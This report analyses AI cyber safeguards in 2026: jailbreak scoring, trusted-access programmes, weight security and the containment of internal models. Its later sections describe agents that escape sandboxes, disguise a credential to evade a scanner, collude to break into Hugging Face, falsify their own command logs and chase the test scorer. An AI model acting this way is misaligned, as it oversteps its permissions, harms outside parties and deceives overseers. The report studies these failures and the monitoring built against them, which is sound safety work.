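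When evaluators measure a jailbreak's severity against existing tools, its severity can also fall without any improvement in the safeguards. For example, FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheap to break. If evaluators count what attackers can get from poorly protected models as already available, weak safeguards at one company make failures at another look less serious. This accurately reflects attackers' options, but it could mislead a developer who wants to know whether its own safeguards work.

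### Outside researchers and the Frontier Model Forum

A common scale could help people who report jailbreaks. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, writes from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables for updating safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. With an agreed scale, a researcher and a developer could at least argue about particular scores, though the scale would not by itself create a deadline for updating safeguards. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It has also opened a channel for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and is setting up a team to monitor the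 main submission channels around the clock.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of an industry framework, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes its aim as a common method for measuring the severity of attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards, and lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws. The framework has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and does not yet intend anyone to rely on the ratings.

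The comparison with software flaws shows that the industry now treats jailbreaks as a continuing problem to be managed. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, argues that a security problem that "will never be fully solved" needs a standard measure of severity, so that organisations can decide what to fix first. A developer needs such a ranking only if it expects to face several jailbreaks and to leave some open while it fixes others. The ranking has no use under Google DeepMind's 2024 standard, which allows no access at all.

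The capability gain score could still help in applying that standard, because somebody has to decide whether a jailbreak reached a dangerous capability or only made the model answer a harmless question it should not have refused. But CJS measures what the model adds to other tools, while the 2024 standard was based on what the model could do. If every leading model could write a devastating computer worm, a jailbreak that made one of them write it might rate CJS-0, even though the capability would be no less dangerous and the jailbreak would give its users access to it.

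## How approved-user programmes and weight security have held

By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI relied on trusted access to limit their strongest cyber models to approved users. Even if the checks on users work, someone might still gain access to these capabilities by borrowing an approved login, stealing the weights or training another model on a restricted model's answers. Another developer might also release a similar model with no checks.

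### How trusted access works

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release generally. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It later invited about 150 more from over 15 countries, among them power, water and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

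Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that by November security teams applied through a Cyber Verification Program and biologists through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, much as Wybitul had proposed a different check for each kind of sensitive knowledge. Mythos 5.2 is still the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, the public product, so approval changes the safeguards that apply to a user but not the weights.

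OpenAI started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and added further tiers in April. The programme is now called Daybreak. These are the levels of access OpenAI offered in November:

| Level | Who can apply | What the user gets | Typical work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | No application needed | General models with normal safeguards | Reviewing and patching code |
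| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not on GPT-6 Astra | Malware analysis, incident response |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on general models, including Astra, and access to specialised cyber models | Penetration testing, developing exploits |

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be an adult with a paid account, prove their identity and register a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in. OpenAI then turns off sign-in by password and by codes sent by email or text message, so a stolen password can't be used to sign in. Existing users had until 1 October to meet these requirements or lose access. OpenAI also considers what the applicant wants to do and may still refuse.

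An approved organisation chooses which employees and projects can use the reduced safeguards. These apply only once someone turns them on, which helps prevent a company from accidentally exposing them through its customer-service chatbot, for example. An intruder with full control of an approved account could probably turn them on too. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model released in November, requests sent through OpenAI's programming interface must also come from approved networks by default, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

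Users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell their access. These rules are harder to enforce than identity requirements, because a consultant who asks for help breaking into a client's network sends much the same prompts as a criminal who has copied the client's name from its website. OpenAI has added checks on whether GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, but the user presumably supplies much of the evidence for it.

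Anthropic's 30-day data retention also applies to Mythos models by default, but some companies insist that it keep nothing. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reported on a zero-retention system that automatically checks prompts and answers for misuse while they stay in the customer's own infrastructure. Until the system is available, eligible customers who already had zero retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic may have little to examine if it later suspects misuse of one of their accounts.

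A user's access tier greatly affects what they can do. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports an OpenAI test of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95%. An attacker would therefore gain far more on these tasks by taking over a Red account than a Blue one, which adds almost nothing to standard access.

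OpenAI was even more cautious with GPT-6 Astra. When it released the model in September, it gave the full cyber features to a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations (Fortune, 2026), so outsiders could not judge how well it had chosen them. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's calibration, but more than two months later, Blue users still had Astra only with standard safeguards.

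### The unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly. They had gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous person familiar with the matter.

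One member of the group worked for Anthropic as a contractor, and the group used that person's credentials, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that this information included the naming formats of earlier models, and traces the Mercor breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that other hackers had compromised.

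The group reportedly got in "by just changing a model name", according to a security executive quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*. If so, the system checked that the contractor had a valid login, but not that the contractor was allowed to use this particular model.

The group reportedly asked Mythos for harmless things such as simple websites, so they didn't need a jailbreak, and even a perfect classifier would not have blocked their requests. Tom's Hardware reports that they kept to harmless tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. They still had access two weeks later. To catch intruders like these, a developer has to look for accounts using models they aren't approved to use, as well as for dangerous requests.

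In a statement quoted in The Standard's *Anthropics Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users*, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the incident extended beyond the vendor's system, according to Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, but the company did not confirm this. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so most of the details still depend on Bloomberg's source and documents.

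If the reports are accurate, the group accessed a restricted model but caused no known harm. A developer working to level 2 of Google DeepMind's 2024 framework might not have counted this as an incident, but one working to level 3 would have failed to meet that level on the first day.

David Lindner, a security chief with 25 years in the industry, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen". Thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and every added company made a leak more likely. He also concluded that China must already have the model. That goes well beyond the evidence, since we can infer little about a foreign government's actions from one contractor's login. But the group doesn't seem to have needed any skills that a government would lack.

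Security keys and approved networks would stop many outsiders who had only a contractor's password. They would be less effective here, because the contractor belonged to the group and could have signed in with his own key and typed the others' questions.

### Which thieves weight security can stop

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need an account to use it, and anyone who copied the weights behind the public Fable 5.2 would also have the basis of Mythos 5.2.

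In a 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attackers each should be able to stop.

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
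| 4 | Leading states' routine operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet achievable and would require further research and help from national security agencies. No leading developer appears to claim to have reached it. Google DeepMind currently recommends "2+" for misuse thresholds, but this does not show that it or anyone else has reached that level.

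When Anthropic raised its security standard in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that specifically target the company. This is roughly RAND's security level 3. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days, which would give the security team time to notice. The limit doesn't help if a thief can get around it, for instance by carrying out a disk.

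RAND set its budgets before AI models could do much of an attacker's work. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a test network that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with professional security controls and no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, failed every time.

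Those costs are within the budget RAND assumes for an amateur attacker, but the test was easier than stealing weights from an AI laboratory would be. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, AISI had turned off one important Windows protection, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The models also ran without safeguards, which an amateur could not ordinarily arrange. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

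Even so, the test suggests that a given level of security will stop fewer attackers as unprotected models improve. A developer that met level 3 against criminals in 2024 might no longer meet it against criminals using a model like Astra. The first theft also becomes more dangerous, because the thief could use the stolen model to attack other developers.

### Copying a model from its answers

A competitor can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the developer's servers. For example, it might collect the model's solutions to a million programming tasks and train its own model on them.

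In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this in more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might have in a few weeks. Many of the accounts could therefore have looked normal when examined one at a time, the same difficulty that Sun and colleagues found with attacks spread over unconnected accounts. Leading developers treat this as a shared problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an issue brief on "adversarial distillation" from the same month.

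Experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation mainly passes on what a model's answers reveal. A competitor that asks a public model about hacking and gets mostly refusals has few exploits to learn from, so refusals and classifiers can slow down copying.

The record of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model whose weights anyone can download, fits this idea. Moonshot says the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. But when AISI and its American counterpart tested it on developing exploits, it scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading US models with their safeguards off. It never took full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the US models did so in 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*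 suggests distillation as a possible explanation. Moonshot may also have trained its model less on exploits.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* reports that Fable 5 also fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 for requests related to distillation. A competitor would therefore be copying the weaker model. Approved users are a more valuable source because they receive the answers that the public version withholds. A security company that secretly passed its Mythos transcripts to a competitor would be supplying training data for the restricted skill.

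### Similar capability from other developers

Even if a developer closed every route to its own model, the same capability could appear elsewhere. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months in general ability.

In July 2026, AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models in cyberattacks. On 70 separate tasks, such as finding flaws in programs and breaking codes, the open-weight GLM-5.2 from June matched Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, open models were about seven months behind. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios, and thinks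 its tests may slightly underestimate open models.

Later tests give very different impressions, depending on the task and the models compared.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developing exploits for a browser engine (AISI and its US counterpart, July) | Kimi K3: 32.2% | Leading US models: 76.2% |
| 32-step attack on a company network (same testers) | Kimi K3: 17 steps | Leading US models: 28.5 steps |
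| Breaking into simulated company networks (Vals, November) | DeepSeek: 73% of objectives | GPT-6 Sol through Daybreak: 81% |
| Finding planted flaws in web applications (A Security, November) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 93% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 86% |

The two November results come from private companies. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that an attempt in Vals's test cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with GPT-6 Sol. In the harder of the test's two scenarios, where the models had to move from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek completed 21 of 31 objectives and GPT-6 Sol completed 27, a wider gap than in the easier scenario. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* notes that A Security ran each model inside the company's own four-agent attack system. That system may have helped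 weaker models keep up.

Neither November test included the strongest restricted models. Vals used GPT-6 Sol, on which OpenAI reduces refusals even for Blue users, and A Security tested no Anthropic model. The tests therefore don't show that open models have caught up with Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber. Open models seem close to the frontier in finding ordinary flaws, but further behind in long attacks and difficult exploits.

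If AISI's range of four to seven months for the lag still holds, an open-weight model that matches GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills would arrive between January and April 2027. The lag could lengthen if developers withhold their best models from the public, because competitors would have less to copy. But nobody can revoke access to weights once they are published, and Kimi K3 already helped with offensive operations without resistance.

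Strictly speaking, this doesn't affect the 2024 standard, which covers Google DeepMind's own models and their descendants. A developer could still show that nobody had accessed the capability through its model, but that would matter much less if attackers could download a similar model.

### Giving defenders a head start

If a capability will soon spread anyway, a developer can use the time before it does to help defenders, a strategy called differential access. Anthropic justified Project Glasswing by predicting that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely. OpenAI likewise argued in April that the best way to reduce national risk was to equip trusted defenders faster than adversaries could adapt.

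Defenders have found many flaws. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to search for weaknesses in the kernel of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, the search produced patches for 948 potential issues and cost $1.2 million, which is about $1,300 per issue.

A study summarised by Mediafax compared 13 Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic does not allow to use the model. The Glasswing companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected, or 36 more per company each month on a base of 29. The gain was only about 40% when they were compared with 26 large companies outside China. The smaller figure is probably the better estimate because those companies are more like the Glasswing partners. It might be too low, because independent bug hunters moved from the partners'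 software to other companies' code and may have raised the number of flaws disclosed there. But Anthropic chose the partners itself, and disclosing a flaw makes people safer only after they install the fix.

Suppose a software company uses an AI model to find a flaw in month one and releases a fix in month three, but a hospital doesn't install it until month nine. The hospital is exposed for two months if attackers get a comparable model in month seven, and for five months if they get one in month four. Giving the software company access sooner would help, but the hospital might gain more from a faster way to install updates.

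By October 2026, so many critical flaws were being disclosed that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, with more people and money going into repairs. The disclosures could also mean that defenders' head start had been too short. Deciding between these readings requires knowing how many of the flaws attackers had already used, as well as how many were disclosed.

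The programmes also hinder defenders who are left out. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), Helton, who tests companies' defences for a living, describes running into Anthropic's new guardrails in April. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company's own investigators found that leading closed models blocked their work as a suspected attack, so they used open-weight models instead.

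Some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. They are partly right. Defenders can download the same models, as Hugging Face did, so the limits need not leave them worse equipped than attackers. But defenders lose the advantage that differential access was supposed to give them, which matters because an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed.

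Selection also favours large and well-connected organisations. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the 13 companies in the study, and individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. Funding helps a small water company pay for a model, but the company still needs staff who can pass the checks and act on what the model finds. Another drawback is that identity checks may require users to hand over a scan of an official document or a video of their face, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*.

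A developer can make its programme fairer by approving more people, but each approval adds another login that someone could share or steal. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals already take part in Daybreak, and it lets approved partners build its cyber models into their own security products. For a bounded-risk target, a few leaked accounts may be acceptable if the programme protects thousands of hospitals and power companies, though the 2024 standard would allow none.

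## Restricted and monitored use inside the developer

Withholding a model from all customers avoids the risks of an approved-user programme, but the developer's staff, contractors, outside evaluators and automated agents will still use the model, often with fewer safeguards than any customer would face. In July 2026, agents running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release broke into Hugging Face's systems.

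Developers switch safeguards off to test what attacks a model could carry out, because a classifier that blocked an attempt would keep evaluators from seeing whether it would have succeeded. The most dangerous version of a model is therefore usually the one that its developer and testers use.

Restricted internal use can fail in two ways. An insider may misuse the model or share a login, as a contractor apparently did with Claude Mythos Preview, or the model may do harmful things that nobody asked it to do. The incidents in this section are all of the second kind. No unauthorised person is known to have obtained the capability in any of them, so under a literal reading of Google DeepMind's 2024 standard, access could still count as prevented, even though Hugging Face was harmed. The two failures are connected, because an agent that can escape its test environment might take passwords or weights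 with it.

### What restricted use would need

In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind called for "highly restricted and monitored internal use" but did not specify what that involved. One way to work out the details is to start from what could go wrong.

| Requirement | Failure it guards against |
| --- | --- |
| A short list of approved people and tasks | An employee uses the model for a private purpose, or starts a job whose risks nobody has considered |
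| No unilateral access to weights | One employee, or an intruder with that employee's login, copies the model |
| Isolated test environments, checked before use | A wrong setting or an unknown software flaw connects a test to the internet |
| Narrow permissions for agents | An agent uses a password meant for one job to do something else |
| Complete logs that agents cannot change | Investigators cannot work out what happened or which systems need repair |
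| Monitoring that can stop an action | Staff find out about an attack after it is over |
| Outside review | A company under commercial pressure overlooks its own failures or plays them down |
| A rule for suspending use | Staff notice a warning sign, but nobody is sure that it justifies stopping |

Several of these measures depend on one another. For example, a monitor can't evaluate actions that aren't logged, and the developer can't suspend a model without knowing where all its copies are running.

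### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a suspension that worked. The company had built a model that could work by itself for very long periods and had used it to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff then began using the model under monitoring.

Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which they ran, but this one often kept trying. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the public project it was working on asked participants to submit results to GitHub. The model followed the project's instructions, spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox, and published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method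 and used it in their own entries. Closing the page would have been just as ineffective if the model had published instructions for making a pathogen.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, and the model disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer detected it. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because each action can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

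OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long jobs, and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

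This approach was reasonable, but when the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue, and the user is the person who most wants the job finished. A second employee with no stake in the result would be a better judge of serious alerts.

The monitoring also covered only part of the company. OpenAI had concentrated on internal coding agents, long sessions and the training runs it considered riskiest. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the company did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. On 20 July, the day OpenAI published its account of the pause, its investigators found evidence that agents in one of its evaluations had attacked Hugging Face.

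### The Hugging Face intrusion

The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can write a working exploit for a known software flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could install software through a shared internal service, which they all accessed with the same password. The service could reach outside systems, so an agent that took control of it could reach them too.

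OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the service to exchange messages with other agents, and also saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and noticed the messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the service and it failed. Investigators then discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

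OpenAI rebuilt the service, stopped giving new jobs the shared password and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again within about a day. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

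Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. By both METR's and OpenAI's accounts, the agents' goal was to pass the test. METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand the program that scored their work, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to copy.

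Many of the agents had no honest way to solve their tasks. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Some of these unsolved tasks were unintentionally impossible. Checks on a test environment before use should therefore include confirming that each task has a solution.

The incident also shows that a short list of approved people is not enough. Approval has to cover the job and its size as well as the person. OpenAI reports that only a small number of its staff used the research model. But the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. If 20 employees each start 1,000 agents, 20,000 copies of the model are running, and nobody can read everything they do.

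The agents' records were not fully reliable either. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own commands, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI keeps another record that the agents could not reach, which is the fifth requirement in the table.

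By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that every job using that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July the company found another saved version still running and shut it down too. It also moved the weights to restricted storage and removed copies from their original locations. To be able to suspend a model quickly, a developer needs an up-to-date list of every copy before anything goes wrong.

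OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack. In its tests after the incident, the software and standing instructions that customers get could reduce a model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This means that OpenAI's own researchers were working with a far more dangerous configuration than anything the company sold.

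### What METR could and could not check

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They had more than 1,000 full transcripts, far too many to read themselves, so AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, did much of the analysis.

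OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledges considering how the report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators, but it stands by what it wrote.

The review is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It can't show whether OpenAI's repairs are adequate, because the earlier incidents during training, the company's own investigation and its planned changes were all out of scope. The public has to rely on OpenAI for those. A reviewer checking restricted internal use would also need to examine the repairs and return later to see whether they still worked.

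### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own evaluations with Irregular, a security-testing partner. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

The agents at OpenAI exploited unknown flaws to get out of a closed environment, whereas the models at Anthropic already had internet access because somebody had mistakenly left it open in an outside company's test environment. A developer has to guard against both kinds of failure. A stronger sandbox with the same wrong setting would not have helped at Anthropic, and checking the settings at OpenAI would not have revealed a flaw that nobody knew about.

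The instructions made matters worse by telling the models that they had no internet access and that the environment was simulated. When the models found evidence that it was real, they may have explained that evidence away. In one case, the fictional target also had the same name as a real website.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had relied mostly on one safeguard, setting up the test environment correctly. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks. It then added a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

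Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and testers confirm this before every evaluation.
- Testers first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and without an internet connection.
- They confirm that the task can be solved.
- They state the limits as instructions, for example "You should not access the internet", because a claim such as "You do not have internet access" may turn out to be false.
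- A monitor that has been told the limits follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model crosses them.

These rules closely address the failures. Their main weakness is that they depend on another company following them. They would also need adapting for tests that require a live internet connection. On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it had deliberately been given access. Anthropic says it will work with evaluators on such tests to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its instructions.

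Much of Anthropic's work on protecting weights predates the incidents. In April, it began reducing the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic concluded that it had overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside companies. Staff had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

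Testing the models' behaviour before release had not revealed the problem either. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its audits had not revealed any sign of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test in which the environment is misconfigured and the task has no permitted solution. The test should catch a repeat of the July incidents, but the company accepts that the most worrying behaviours are still difficult to find before release.

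Other developers may have similar problems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without humans knowing.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its counterpart to Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Before August 2026, the highest cybersecurity rating that OpenAI had given a model was High. The next level is Critical, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

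- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

A model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, because people outside the company are no longer the only concern. A model that can break into hardened systems by itself could cause severe harm while it is still being trained, and someone who stole an unfinished version would already have a powerful weapon.

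On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted tools and network access, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical level.

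OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and did not restart its large frontier run until 28 August. Reinforcement learning is the stage at which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score, so it often involves running code and using tools. Much of the new isolation is meant for this stage. OpenAI designed the isolation so that breaking into one job or one supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet.

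In the new monitoring, activation classifiers first flag suspicious cases and pass them to stronger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its whole series of actions. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

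When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the staff on call needed a reason to stop an evaluation. The new rule is probably the most valuable change on the list, because people had received the earlier alarms and let the work continue.

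However, a rule triggered by a Critical finding takes effect only after a model already has the dangerous capability. Astra must have acquired its skills before the August evaluations revealed them, during training that the new requirements did not yet cover. A developer could avoid this by applying the strictest controls from the start of any training run that could plausibly produce a Critical model. OpenAI has moved in that direction by monitoring the training of models at Sol's level and above.

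OpenAI also tested whether Astra would cheat when given the opportunity. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and added decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a known failure, but OpenAI built the test after learning what had happened at Hugging Face, and future failures may be different.

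The period of restricted use was short, as OpenAI began releasing Astra less than a month after its first warning. The accompanying *Safety overview* lists stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) among the steps the company took to secure internal work. OpenAI's test for release was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It used internal restrictions to prepare the model for customers and never proposed them as a permanent way to keep the capability from everyone else.

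### Changes since September

On 20 September, soon after OpenAI introduced its new system, a model in training used a fault in the service that looks up internet addresses to get limited access to the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

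The monitoring and the decision to stop were far better than in July. The isolation failed again, two months after OpenAI had started rebuilding it. The cause was again a weakness that the model found before the company did.

OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring, which sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but the test favored the monitoring because the engineers knew what kind of attack they were looking for. The 30 minutes also appear to be counted from a later escape, since OpenAI's timeline shows agents first reaching an outside website about three days before the break-in.

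In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which can stop a research job from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from a Chinese technology site, explains that the control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams do not each have to build their own off switch. That could have helped in July, when OpenAI needed more than a week to find the last running version.

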